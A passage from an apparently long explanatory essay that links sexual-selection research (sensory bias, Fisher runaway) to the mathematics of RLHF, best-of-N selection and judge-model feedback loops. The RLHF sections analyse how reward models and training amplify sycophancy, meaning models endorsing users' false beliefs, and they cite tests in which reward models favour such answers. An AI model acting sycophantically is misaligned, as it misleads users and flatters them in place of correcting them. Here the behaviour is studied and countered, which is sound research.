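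It is less clear what the females originally preferred. Rosenthal (1998), in *Female preference for swords in Xiphophorus helleri reflects a bias*, showed green swordtail females images of males with and without swords. Their preference for the sworded male disappeared when Rosenthal enlarged the swordless male's image to the same total length. Ord concludes that the bias was for large males, and that growing a sword is a way to look large that takes few resources. Basolo's platyfish experiments can't rule this out, because a male presumably looks shorter with a transparent attachment than with a coloured one.

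However, Basolo (1998), in *Evolutionary change in a receiver bias*, found that *Priapella* females preferred swords without preferring larger bodies. A preference for size may therefore explain why swordtail females prefer swords today without fully explaining why their ancestors did.

If the Fisher process had strengthened the preference after the sword appeared, the preference should be stronger in swordtails than in *Priapella*, but Basolo found that it was stronger in *Priapella*. This result fits better with a preference that weakened, either because it reduced females' fitness or because females evolved resistance, than with the Fisher process. The comparison covers only one pair of species, though, and the preference might instead have strengthened in *Priapella* after the two lineages separated.

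### Frog calls, egg-spots and white dots

Male túngara frogs can add a short sound called a chuck to their calls. Basolo's 1996 review describes how Ryan and colleagues compared them with a related species, *Physalaemus coloradorum*, whose males don't chuck. Both species have an organ in the inner ear that is most sensitive at about 2,200 Hz, and the family tree suggests that their common ancestor did too. Túngara chucks stimulate this organ. When researchers added chucks to synthetic calls, *P. coloradorum* females preferred them to calls without chucks. This was the only case Basolo knew of in which researchers had traced the bias to a particular sense organ. In swordtails, they had shown a preference but hadn't found what in the fish's eyes or brain produced it.

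The egg-spots of African cichlid fish are another candidate. Males of about 1,500 species have yellow, orange or reddish spots on the anal fin. The females carry their eggs in their mouths. After a female picks up her eggs, the male displays his spots and she snatches at them, which brings her mouth close to his sperm.

Egger, Klaefiger and colleagues (2011), in *A Sensory Bias Has Triggered the Evolution of Egg-Spots in Cichlid Fishes*, tested a species from an early branch of this group, which presumably never had egg-spots. They showed 20 females two moving images of the same male on a computer screen, one with a spot added. The spot covered less than 1% of the male's side, yet females spent more time near the spotted image and followed it more often. In a control test, another 15 females showed no preference between images of a male with and without the red edge on his fin, so females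 don't respond to just any red mark.

Egger and colleagues then offered cichlids of many species dots in five colours. Most species pecked mainly at yellow, orange or red dots, including species that branched off before egg-spots evolved. The exceptions were weak, such as one species that pecked green dots 30 times and orange dots 29 times. Males shared the preference, as did species that don't carry eggs in their mouths, so Egger and colleagues think it began as a taste for nutritious orange food and not as a way of recognising eggs. The experiments support an older attraction to the colour, but fish that follow an image on a screen may not choose mates the same way.

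The evidence from birds is weaker. About a quarter of the 134 species of estrildid finches have white dots on their plumage, usually in both sexes, and their common ancestor probably had none. Mizuno and Soma (2023), in *Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches*, showed 95 birds from 12 species a sheet of printed white dots and a sheet of white stripes, and counted how often they looked at each. Hungry birds directed an estimated 61.5% of their looks at the dots and fed birds 56.1%, though chance could explain the fed birds' result. Neither dotted plumage nor a diet that included termites predicted a stronger preference.

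Mizuno and Soma interpret the effect of hunger as a sign that the bias came from searching for food. But every bird was tested hungry on the first day and fed on the second, so the birds may have lost interest in the dots. The estimated probability that the common ancestor had the preference is also only 62.2% based on hungry birds, and 52.0% based on fed ones. And a bird that looks at a pattern doesn't necessarily prefer mates that have it.

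### Preferences that only mate-seekers have

If a preference comes from outside mating, females should show it even when they aren't looking for a mate. *Why do ovigerous females approach courting males?* (Chou and Backwell, 2016) tested this in fiddler crabs, whose males wave one enlarged claw at females. Females already carrying fertilised eggs can't mate, but they sometimes lose their burrows and approach males while searching for a new one. Chou and Backwell offered both egg-carrying females and females looking for a mate a choice between two robotic claws. The numbers are counts of females that chose the first and second option.

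| Choice offered | Seeking a mate | Carrying eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Fast or slow waving, equal distance | 35 and 9 | 24 and 10 |
| Leading or following wave, equal distance | 40 and 20 | 21 and 13 |
| Identical waving, 20 cm or 10 cm away | 4 and 17 | 6 and 14 |
| Leading wave at 20 cm or following wave at 10 cm | 12 and 10 | 3 and 17 |

Mate-seekers and egg-carriers both preferred fast waving, probably because it makes a male easier to find. Chou and Backwell conclude that only mate-seekers prefer a male who leads, meaning that his wave comes just before his neighbour's. In the test at equal distances, 67% of mate-seekers and 62% of egg-carriers chose the leader. The egg-carriers' result fell short of statistical significance, but the two percentages are so close that the test is poor evidence for a difference between the groups.

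The tests at unequal distances are more convincing. A leading wave from the farther robot raised the share of mate-seekers that went to it from 19% to 55%, while the share of egg-carriers fell from 30% to 15%. So some preferences probably evolved through mating, even in an animal that also has a bias that arose outside it. The experiment can't show whether the Fisher process or information about male quality was responsible.

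### Measuring Fisher's correlation

Researchers can look for the genetic correlation between ornament and preference by raising many families and checking whether males with large ornaments tend to have sisters with strong preferences.

Greenfield and colleagues (2014), in *The dilemma of Fisherian sexual selection*, combined published measurements of the genetic correlation between trait and preference. They found a significant positive correlation in fewer than 20% of species, and the weighted average across all species was only slightly above zero. No thorough study that covered several subgroups of a species found a significant positive correlation. They suggest that the correlation may come and go, and that even so it might be enough to maintain mate choice in a population.

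*Fisher's sons' effect in sexual selection* (2016) argues that most experimental designs had too little statistical power to detect a correlation of realistic size, so their failure to find one is almost uninformative.

Simulations in *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating* suggest that a realistic correlation is small, generally below 0.2, mainly because females don't compare many males. In a survey of 20 species, the average number of males a female inspected had a median of 2.9. When simulated females could inspect at most five males and natural selection was absent, the correlation reached no more than 0.2. With a limit of 20 males it reached 0.4, and with 100 it could approach 1.

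A standard power calculation shows that a researcher needs about 190 independent pairs of values to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, and about 780 for a correlation of 0.1. Those figures assume that the researcher knows each family's genetic values exactly. In practice, researchers estimate those values from a few relatives, so they need many more families.

The missing correlations don't refute Fisher's theory, because the tests had low power, but they don't support it either. A weak correlation also makes the process slow, even where $B/G$ is large enough for runaway. The simulation study concludes that rapid coevolution of preference and ornament is unlikely in nature. It is most likely in species whose males gather to display, because females can compare more of them.

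Researchers often measure only some of the quantities the theory needs. *Unraveling mate choice evolution through indirect genetic effects*, for example, found that crickets inherit differences in attractiveness but didn't calculate the correlation between attractive traits and the preference for them.

### The dispute over indirect selection

Selection on a preference is direct when the preference affects survival or the number of offspring non-genetically, for instance by leading females to males who are better fathers. It is indirect when genes for the preference spread because they occur together with other successful genes, as in Fisher's theory and the good genes theory. Many biologists think indirect selection must be weaker, so even a small reduction in survival or reproduction from being choosy would cancel it.

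Fry (2022), in *A reexamination of theoretical arguments that indirect selection on mate preference*, traces this view to a 1997 paper by Kirkpatrick and Barton. They calculated that good genes could shift the average preference by at most 0.035 standard deviations per generation, and said that direct selection on other traits can be more than ten times as strong. Fry redid the comparison using average rates of evolution from the source they cited, and by that standard 0.035 is very fast. The fastest average was 0.015, for mammals that had colonised new places within the last 300 years, and the average for mammals since the last ice age was 0.00015.

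This removes Kirkpatrick and Barton's evidence, but it doesn't show that indirect selection is strong. Their estimate of 0.035 was an upper limit that assumed perfect correlations at two steps. Average rates over thousands of years also hide reversals, so they can make selection in any one generation look weaker than it was.

Other biologists make a simpler argument. The equation for indirect selection contains a genetic correlation, which is usually well below 1, and the equation for direct selection doesn't. Fry replies that direct selection also works through a chain of steps, which the usual equation leaves out. A female who prefers bright males benefits from better fathers only if her preference gets her a brighter mate and brighter males really are better fathers. With those steps written out, the ratio of indirect to direct selection is

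$$\left|\frac{\Delta_I}{\Delta_D}\right| = h_T \left|\frac{r_{TW}}{\rho_{TS}}\right| \sqrt{\frac{G_W}{V_S}}$$

- $h_T$ is the square root of the ornament's heritability, the share of its variation that comes from genes.
- $r_{TW}$ is the genetic correlation between the ornament and overall fitness.
- $\rho_{TS}$ is the correlation between the ornament and the non-genetic benefit a male provides, such as care.
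- $G_W$ is the genetic variance in fitness.
- $V_S$ is the variance among males in the non-genetic benefit.

Suppose the heritability is 0.49 and the two correlations are equal. If $V_S$ equals $G_W$, indirect selection is 0.7 times as strong as direct selection. If males provide little besides sperm, so that $V_S$ is a hundredth of $G_W$, indirect selection is seven times as strong. Which kind is stronger therefore depends on the species.

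However, Fry's formula concerns good genes, and Fry accepts that Fisher's runaway is especially sensitive to the fitness lost in searching for a mate. The paper makes indirect selection more plausible in general, but it doesn't provide the correlations that Greenfield and colleagues failed to find.

Fry also points out a weakness in the sensory bias theory. Suppose a taste for orange food leads females to choose worse mates. Unless the same genes completely determine both preferences, selection can eventually separate them, so that females keep the useful taste in food but choose better mates. A harmful bias can last only while something pushes the feeding preference away from its best value. So a pre-existing bias may explain how an ornament started without explaining why females still prefer it.

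### Artificial neural networks as receivers

Some biologists have simulated the chooser instead. In 1993 Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak used a small artificial neural network to model a female's visual system. They selected for networks that responded to an image of the right kind of male and ignored other images. According to Basolo's 1996 review, such networks sometimes responded more strongly to patterns they had never encountered than to those they had evolved to recognise.

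This can happen because selection acts only on responses to the images the network is shown. Suppose a network has to respond to a tail of length 5 and ignore one of length 3. A rule that gives longer tails higher scores works, but it also scores a tail of length 8 above one of length 5. The preference for very long tails has no effect until a male grows one. Reward models could acquire hidden preferences in the same way, in addition to any biases they inherit from pretraining.

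Marian Dawkins and Tim Guilford objected in 1995 that networks this simple are a poor guide to real nervous systems. Steven Phelps and Michael Ryan partly answered the objection by comparing networks with real animals. They trained networks to recognise the túngara frog's call, and found that the networks' responses to unfamiliar calls helped predict those of female frogs. In later work they first trained some networks on a series of reconstructed ancestral calls. These networks' responses matched the females' more closely than those of networks with other training histories, although all the networks ended up learning the same call. A receiver's biases can therefore depend on what it learned earlier as well as on its current task.

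Rebecca Fuller's 2009 simulations gave less support to sensory bias. When Fuller selected networks for preferring food of one colour, their preference for mates of that colour rose only slightly and inconsistently. Networks could also evolve to prefer red food and blue mates about as easily as red food and red mates. These results agree with Fry's point that a bias from feeding need not maintain a mate preference for long.

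### How firm the biology is

Pre-existing bias has the best experimental support of these mechanisms. Females in several groups respond to traits that their own males lack, and in the swordtails the conclusion still held after a major revision of the family tree. The experiments are less informative about where the biases came from, and the finch results would be weak evidence on their own.

The Fisher process is mathematically sound, but most measurements of the genetic correlation it depends on, between ornament and preference, are inconclusive. None of the animal studies described here followed an ornament and a preference for enough generations to see whether both accelerated. The biology is therefore stronger evidence that models will pick up their judges' existing quirks than that the models' behavior and the judges' quirks will escalate together.

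## How a fixed judge changes a model: the mathematics

A fixed judge's effect on a model follows from a few lines of algebra. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives this effect for sycophancy, which it defines as endorsing a user's false belief. Most of the paper's results hold for any feature of a response.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Shapira and colleagues write the price of the KL penalty as $1/\beta$, where the formula given earlier had $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ therefore means a cheaper penalty and stronger pressure from the judge. For a single prompt, training tries to maximise

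$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. The easiest way to find the maximum is to guess it and then check.

1. Multiply each response's starting probability by $e^{\beta r(y)}$, and divide by the average weight $Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\beta r}]$ so that the results add up to one. This gives $\pi^*(y) = \pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}/Z$.
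2. Take logarithms and solve for the reward: $r(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \log Z\right]$.
3. Put this into $J$. The terms in $\pi_0$ cancel, which leaves $J(\pi) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z - \frac{1}{\beta} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$.
4. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are the same. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy, and no other policy does as well.

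*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives the same proof and notes that the last term in step 3 is exactly how far any other policy falls short of $\pi^*$. Real training gets near $\pi^*$ at best, so results derived from $\pi^*$ describe an ideal case.

### The covariance theorem and Price's equation

Let $g(y)$ measure some feature of a response, such as whether it agrees with the user's mistake. Its average under $\pi^*$ is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$. Subtracting the starting average gives Theorem 1 of Shapira and colleagues:

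$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\text{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\; e^{\beta r}\right)$$

Since $Z$ is positive, the feature becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with the weight $e^{\beta r}$ among the starting model's responses. So a judge that rewards only organisation will make flattery more common if the starting model's flattering answers tend to be better organised.

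Theorem 1 is the Price equation applied to a whole stage of training. Soubki and colleagues applied it to single training steps. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) derives the equation from two collections, "parents" and "offspring". Parent $i$ makes up a share $q_i$ of the first collection, and its offspring make up a share $q_i'$ of the second. Its fitness is the growth factor $w_i = q_i'/q_i$. If $z_i$ is the parent's trait and $\Delta z_i$ is the change in that trait from parent to offspring, the equation's two terms are $\text{Cov}(w,z)$ and $\mathbb{E}(w\,\Delta z)$, which Gardner calls selection and transmission. They match the terms of training as follows.

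| Price's equation | Training against a fixed judge |
|---|---|
| One organism, $i$ | One possible response, $y$ |
| The population | All possible responses to one prompt |
| Share before, $q_i$ | Starting probability, $\pi_0(y)$ |
| Share after, $q_i'$ | Trained probability, $\pi^*(y)$ |
| Fitness, $w_i$ | $e^{\beta r(y)}/Z$ |
| Trait, $z_i$ | Feature, $g(y)$ |
| Selection, $\text{Cov}(w,z)$ | $\text{Cov}(g, e^{\beta r})/Z$ |
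| Transmission, $\mathbb{E}(w\,\Delta z)$ | Zero |

The transmission term is zero, as it was for Soubki and colleagues, because a response's text stays the same. *The Price Equation Program* also gives this special case. Biologists can seldom drop this term so easily, because offspring usually differ from their parents.

Price's equation only describes a change after it has happened, while Theorem 1 predicts the change, because its fitnesses come from the judge's scores before training and not from the outcome afterwards. Unlike Price's equation, Theorem 1 has to assume that training reaches $\pi^*$.

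### From 1% to 99% with the same judge

Suppose the feature is either present or absent, and a fraction $p$ of the starting model's responses have it. Let $m_1$ be the average weight $e^{\beta r}$ of responses with the feature and $m_0$ the average weight of the others. The theorem then becomes

$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Population geneticists use the same formula for a gene that a haploid organism either has or lacks. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* uses this case as its simplest example. The factor $p(1-p)$ measures how much the responses vary. It is largest when half of them have the feature and zero when all or none do.

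Suppose a quirk appears in 1% of responses, and the judge scores those responses higher than the rest by a fixed gap. If the gap times $\beta$ equals 3, training multiplies the odds of the quirk by $e^3$, or about 20. Odds of 1 to 99 become about 20 to 99, so the quirk now appears in about 17% of responses. If developers then use the trained model as the new starting point and repeat the training with the same judge, the odds are multiplied by about 20 again.

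| | Share with the quirk | Gain in percentage points | Logarithm of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0% | | −4.6 |
| After round 1 | 16.9% | 15.9 | −1.6 |
| After round 2 | 80.3% | 63.4 | 1.4 |
| After round 3 | 98.8% | 18.5 | 4.4 |

The judge's preference is the same in every round, and the logarithm of the odds rises by exactly 3 each time. This is exaggeration under a fixed judge, though a plot of only the first two rounds could be mistaken for a runaway because the gain quadruples. In a runaway, the preference would strengthen from round to round, and the logarithm of the odds would rise by more each time.

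The quirk grows past 17% because the reference point moves. If developers had kept penalising distance from the original model, a second round would have produced the same $\pi^*$, with the quirk still at 17%. Three rounds with a moving reference have the same effect as one round with the penalty at a third of its strength, because the weights multiply: $e^{\beta r} \cdot e^{\beta r} \cdot e^{\beta r} = e^{3\beta r}$.

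Unlike a share, which can't exceed 100%, a quantity such as length can keep growing. Suppose the lengths of responses follow a bell curve with a mean of 300 words and a standard deviation of 100, and each extra word adds 0.01 to $\beta r$. Multiplying a bell curve by an exponential shifts it by the variance times the slope, here $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$ words, without changing its width. So the average rises by 100 words each round, from 300 to 400, then 500, then 600. This is close to Lande's equation for the ornament, in which the change per generation is also a variance times a force of selection. The growth is steady, and it would speed up only if the judge valued each extra word more. Real judges presumably stop rewarding length at some point, which would slow the growth.

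A feature that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero. But a language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability, so in practice the important distinction is between features that turn up in training samples and features too rare to be sampled.

Shapira and colleagues note that if a model is confident of the right answer whatever the user believes, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero, which "effectively eliminates" amplification. That holds for a single round at moderate pressure, but amplification can still build up over several rounds. With the same gap as before, a quirk that starts in one response in 10,000 reaches 0.2% of responses after one round, 4% after two and 45% after three.

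### Weak and strong pressure

When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is approximately $1 + \beta r$, and the theorem simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] \approx \beta\,\text{Cov}_{\pi_0}(g, r)$$

For a feature that a response either has or lacks, the direction of change then depends only on whether responses with it score higher on average than those without it. The approximation is less reliable for the size of the change. In the example above, it predicts a rise of 3 percentage points in the first round, but the true rise is almost 16.

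At high pressure, even the direction of the shift can change, because exponential weights give so much influence to the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues prove this with an example, given here with numbers filled in. Half of a model's responses flatter the user, and all of these score 1. Among the rest, 99 in 100 score 0 and one in 100 scores 10. The flattering responses have the higher average, 1 against 0.1, and at $\beta = 0.2$ their share rises from 50% to 53%. At $\beta = 0.5$ it falls to 40%, and at $\beta = 1$ to about 1%, because the rare responses that score 10 now outweigh all the others. Similarly, a few very high-scoring flattering responses can make flattery more common even when honest responses score higher on average. An audit that compares only average scores could therefore get the direction wrong for a model trained hard against the judge.

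### Choosing the best of N

Best-of-N selection has its own version of the theorem. Let $U(y)$ be the fraction of the starting model's responses that score no higher than $y$. For $y$ to win, each of the other $N-1$ samples has to score no higher, which happens with probability $U(y)^{N-1}$, and any of the $N$ samples could be the one that wins. Ignoring ties, selection therefore multiplies the probability of $y$ by $N\,U(y)^{N-1}$, a factor that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) also derives. The average level of a feature changes by

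$$N\,\text{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\; U^{N-1}\right)$$

Unlike the result for the KL penalty, this one does not require training to have reached an optimum. It describes exactly what the sampling does.

If a judge ranks every response with the quirk above every response without it, a response with the quirk wins whenever the $N$ samples include one. A quirk in 1% of responses then appears in 8% of winners when $N$ is 8, and in 47% when $N$ is 64. An $N$ of about 18 matches one round of the earlier example. Only the ranking determines the winner, so the size of the score gap has no effect here, though it does under a KL penalty.

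The two methods don't generally produce the same policy. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three possible responses in which best-of-N differs clearly from the optimum under the penalty until $N$ is about 50. But the two methods' gains can scale in the same way. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) applied both to the same pools of 8,192 responses per prompt, using reward models trained on different numbers of comparisons. Under either method, the gain in a separate "gold" reward, which stood in for true quality, grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

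### How raters' bias enters the reward

Optimisation amplifies a reward gap but doesn't create one, so the gap has to come from the reward model, and usually from the people who compared the responses. Shapira and colleagues trace it to what they call mixed pairs, in which one response endorses the user's mistake and the other corrects it. Their measure of bias is the average, over all mixed pairs, of the log-odds $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, where $P$ is the probability that a rater prefers the endorsing response.

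If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly and there is unlimited data, the average reward gap between endorsing and correcting responses equals this measure, because the fitted model must represent every pair's log-odds as a difference between two scores. For instance, if raters prefer the endorsing response 60% of the time in every mixed pair, the gap is about 0.41. A $\beta$ of 7.4 then turns this fairly mild bias into the factor of 20 in the example above.

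The endorsing response's win rate alone doesn't determine whether the reward gap is positive or negative. Suppose 95% of endorsing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 5% are so bad that they win once in 10,000 comparisons. Raters then choose the endorsing response in 57% of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds (−0.08) and the reward gap are both slightly negative, because a few overwhelming defeats outweigh many narrow wins.

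Real preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so the bias measure can be misleading. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses where the bias is +0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07. They also prove that if the reward model's predicted probabilities for mixed pairs are off by $\varepsilon$ on average, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the gap is at least the bias minus $\varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$. With an average error of 2 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, any bias above about 0.22 guarantees a positive gap. A bias of 0.22 corresponds to raters preferring the endorsing response about 56% of the time.

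Raters might favour endorsement because it seems more supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and don't test it.

### Tests on public reward models

To find out how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues added user pressure to factual questions. In one version, the user suggests a wrong answer and adds "but I'm really not sure". In another, the user challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 128 responses, instructing the model to support the user in half of them and to be accurate in the other half. They then scored the responses with three public reward models of about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons.

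On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the responses that agreed with the user's error scored higher on average. The proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher for "Are you sure?"

The instructions to support the user may also have made responses warmer or more confident. Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or strength of sentiment, so the reward models may partly have been scoring style. The figure also means that the average score favoured correction on most prompts. Whether training makes a model more sycophantic overall depends on how many prompts tilt each way, how large the score gaps are, and how often the model already agrees.

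A second experiment tested whether the tilt predicts the effect of selection. The researchers divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N with a different model generating the responses. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts tilted toward agreement and fell on the others. The same reward model measured the tilt and selected the responses, so the tilt was expected to predict the result to some extent. But the tilt was measured on staged responses from another model, and the theorem guarantees a result only for responses from the model being selected from. The experiment therefore shows that an audit of one model's outputs can indicate which way selection will shift another model's responses.

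The second model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before. This fits the theory but is weaker evidence, because the researchers used an existing public model instead of training one against the reward models they had measured.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that keeps sycophancy from rising. It subtracts a penalty of $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$, or zero if that is negative, from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief. In the 1% example the penalty equals the reward gap, so the quirk would stay at 1% no matter how many rounds followed. Developers would need a reliable way to detect such agreement during training, and the policy might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. This exact correction is untested, but Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

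### Whether gradient training counts as selection

This section describes training as selection, so it has to answer Kidd's objection that gradient descent has no population. Training usually involves one network, whose weights all change a little at each step. Borgstede (2025), in *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings*, describes the same difficulty for animals that learn by reinforcement, where it is unclear what would count as parents and offspring.

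In Theorem 1, the population consists of responses, not networks. The theorem requires a distribution of responses before training and another after it, with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r}/Z$. It applies to any training procedure that produces this reweighting. Best-of-N multiplies the probabilities by a different factor, $N\,U^{N-1}$, but its covariance formula also requires only a distribution of responses.

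*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) makes a more ambitious argument about the weights themselves. In a population of networks with different weights, selection changes the average weights by their covariance matrix times the slope of performance on the weights. As the networks become more alike, that slope approaches the ordinary gradient at a single point. Something else must then replace the covariance matrix in scaling the step in each direction, and learning algorithms differ in what they use. Frank's argument shows that selection and gradient descent have a common form, but they may reach different results because the scaling affects where a process goes.

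*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues for comparing training with breeding, since developers choose what to reward much as breeders choose which dogs to mate. It also notes that breeders have to wait for useful variation to appear, while gradient descent adjusts every weight on every example. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stresses that the results of natural selection had to fit into about 750 megabytes of DNA. These differences are good reasons to doubt that a trained model will resemble an evolved animal, but they don't count against the covariance theorem. If anything, they suggest that training can fit a judge's preferences more closely than breeding could.

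The objection is stronger for speed. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) considers a model that mixes several policies and learns how much to use each. The policies' shares follow the replicator equation exactly under natural gradient ascent, which measures each step by how much it changes the output probabilities, but they follow a distorted version of the equation under ordinary gradient ascent.

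*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) identifies a similar distortion in the standard method for reinforcement learning. The method's update contains an extra factor equal to the response's current probability, which slows the growth of rare responses. With only two responses, the log-odds of one at 1% rise about a twenty-fifth as fast as they would at 50%, whereas under the replicator equation they rise equally fast at both probabilities. The change in a feature is still its covariance with a growth rate, but that growth rate depends on how common each response already is. A feature spread over many individually rare responses can therefore become less common even if those responses score better than average.

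Hennes and colleagues showed this slowness in a coin-matching game against an opponent that played heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails for the rest. By then, the standard method had made tails so improbable that it took a long time to recover, while a method that follows the replicator equation adapted quickly. In a language model, the same effect would make a rare quirk slow to spread at first and an established quirk slow to disappear after developers corrected the judge.

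Shared weights are a harder problem because the theorem treats each prompt separately, as if training could change the responses to one prompt without affecting any other. In a real network, an update on one prompt changes the responses to many others, including prompts the judge never scores. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that training selects among patterns inside the network according to the behaviour they cause, and such a pattern could be active in many contexts. The habit of mentioning goblins in OpenAI's models spread beyond the "Nerdy" personality in roughly this way.

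Price's equation still describes the change on unscored prompts, since each response's probability grows or shrinks by some factor, but nobody can calculate that factor from the judge's scores. Borgstede's version of the equation allows for similar indirect effects in animals, by letting reinforcement of one behaviour also strengthen others in proportion to their similarity. To apply it to a language model, researchers would have to measure which prompts and responses the network treats as similar.

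## When judge and model should run away together

A runaway can happen only if the judge values a quirk more as the quirk spreads. In animals, a genetic correlation or learning can cause this. Training involves no mating between judge and model, so something else has to link the two.

### What could replace inheritance

Developers often retrain a reward model on responses from the latest policy. Independent labels can correct the judge, so retraining alone doesn't couple the two. They become coupled if the raters' taste shifts with what they read, much as some crickets' standards depend on the males around them. Someone who has read hundreds of long answers may start to find a short one careless. Raters also lose the chance to correct the judge once nearly every response has the quirk, because they seldom see a pair in which only one response has it.

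A judge built from the policy's own weights is the closest match to inheritance. In self-rewarding training, one model writes the responses and scores them, so an update that makes a quirk more probable can also change how the model scores it. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) treats this coupling between policy and reward as measurable and links strong coupling to a growing tendency to over-reward confident mistakes.

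A judge can also supply the labels used to train its successor. The successor then picks up the quirk at roughly the same strength. The main danger is that these labels replace the human ones that could have corrected the judge.

### A two-variable model

The following equations are an illustration and don't come from a published paper. Let $z$ be the strength of a quirk in the outputs and $w$ the weight the judge gives it, with both at zero in the neutral state:

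$$\frac{dz}{dt} = a(w - cz), \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = k\,\frac{dz}{dt} - d\,w$$

- $a$ is how fast training changes the policy.
- $c$ is the cost of the quirk to the model, such as a KL penalty or measured loss of accuracy.
- $k$ is the coupling, or how much the judge's weight rises when the quirk grows by one unit.
- $d$ is the outside anchor, which pulls the judge's weight back to zero.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $dw/dt = (ak - d)w - akc\,z$. For two linear equations like these, small disturbances die out if the trace of the coefficient matrix is negative and its determinant is positive. The determinant here is $acd$, which is positive whenever the quirk has a cost and the judge has an anchor. The trace is $a(k-c) - d$, so the neutral state is unstable when

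$$a(k - c) > d, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad k > c + \frac{d}{a}$$

The ratio $d/a$ matters because an anchor that corrects the judge slowly is of little use against a policy that changes quickly. The table uses $a = 0.1$ and $c = 0.5$, and starts with no quirk in the outputs and the judge's weight at 1.

| $k$ | $d$ | $k$ must exceed | $z$ at time 20 | At 50 | At 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
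| 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.3 | Settles at 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | Settles at 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 6.4 | 147 | 22,025 | Runs away |
| 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.7 | 4.6 | 47 | 1,281 | Runs away |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 6.7 | −26 | Runs away in widening swings |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.0 | Settles at 0 |

When the coupling is 0.3, the judge and model settle whatever the anchor's value, because the coupling is smaller than the cost. When the coupling is 1.5, they run away together if the anchor is 0.05 but settle if it is 0.2.

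The runaway at $d = 0.05$ reverses direction. The quirk peaks at 6.7, falls back through zero at about time 73, and reaches −41 by time 121. The coupling raises the judge's weight only while the quirk is growing. When growth slows, the anchor pulls the weight down, the quirk starts to shrink, and the coupling then drives the weight down further. If the quirk were length, answers would become far too long and then far too short. With these numbers, the quirk escalates in a single direction only if $d$ is below about 0.027.

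Without an anchor, the condition for runaway is $k > c$. This has the same form as Lande's condition, with $k$ in place of $B/G$ and $c$ as the slope of the line $w = cz$, anywhere on which the system can rest. Any anchor reduces that line to a single point, as happens in the biological models when choosing lowers fitness.

The anchor may have a quirk of its own. If human raters give the quirk a weight $w^*$, the last term becomes $-d(w - w^*)$. The threshold for runaway stays the same, but a stable system now settles at $z = w^*/c$ instead of zero. Human labels can therefore prevent a runaway while still passing the raters' tastes to the model.

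The model has no saturation, so nothing in it slows the growth of an extreme quirk. It also covers only one trait, while real outputs have many, each with its own coupling, and suppressing one may let another grow. When $k$ is positive, the model also excludes the case where developers retrain the judge to resist the quirk.

### A loop in which the coupling changes

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) analyses a model that grades itself by majority vote. The model answers each of $N$ problems several times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. Each problem has two possible answers, and the log-odds of one over the other equal a term specific to that problem plus $\lambda$ times a term shared across problems. The shared term could be a preference for a format or a particular number, so it behaves like a quirk.

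With three answers per problem, the average push on a problem where one answer has probability $p$ is

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This pushes each problem towards the answer that is already more probable. Suppose half the problems lean towards each answer, so their pushes on the shared part cancel. If $p$ is between about 21% and 79%, a small shared shift towards one answer strengthens the pushes in its own direction and weakens those against it, so the shift grows. Outside that range, the net push reverses the shift.

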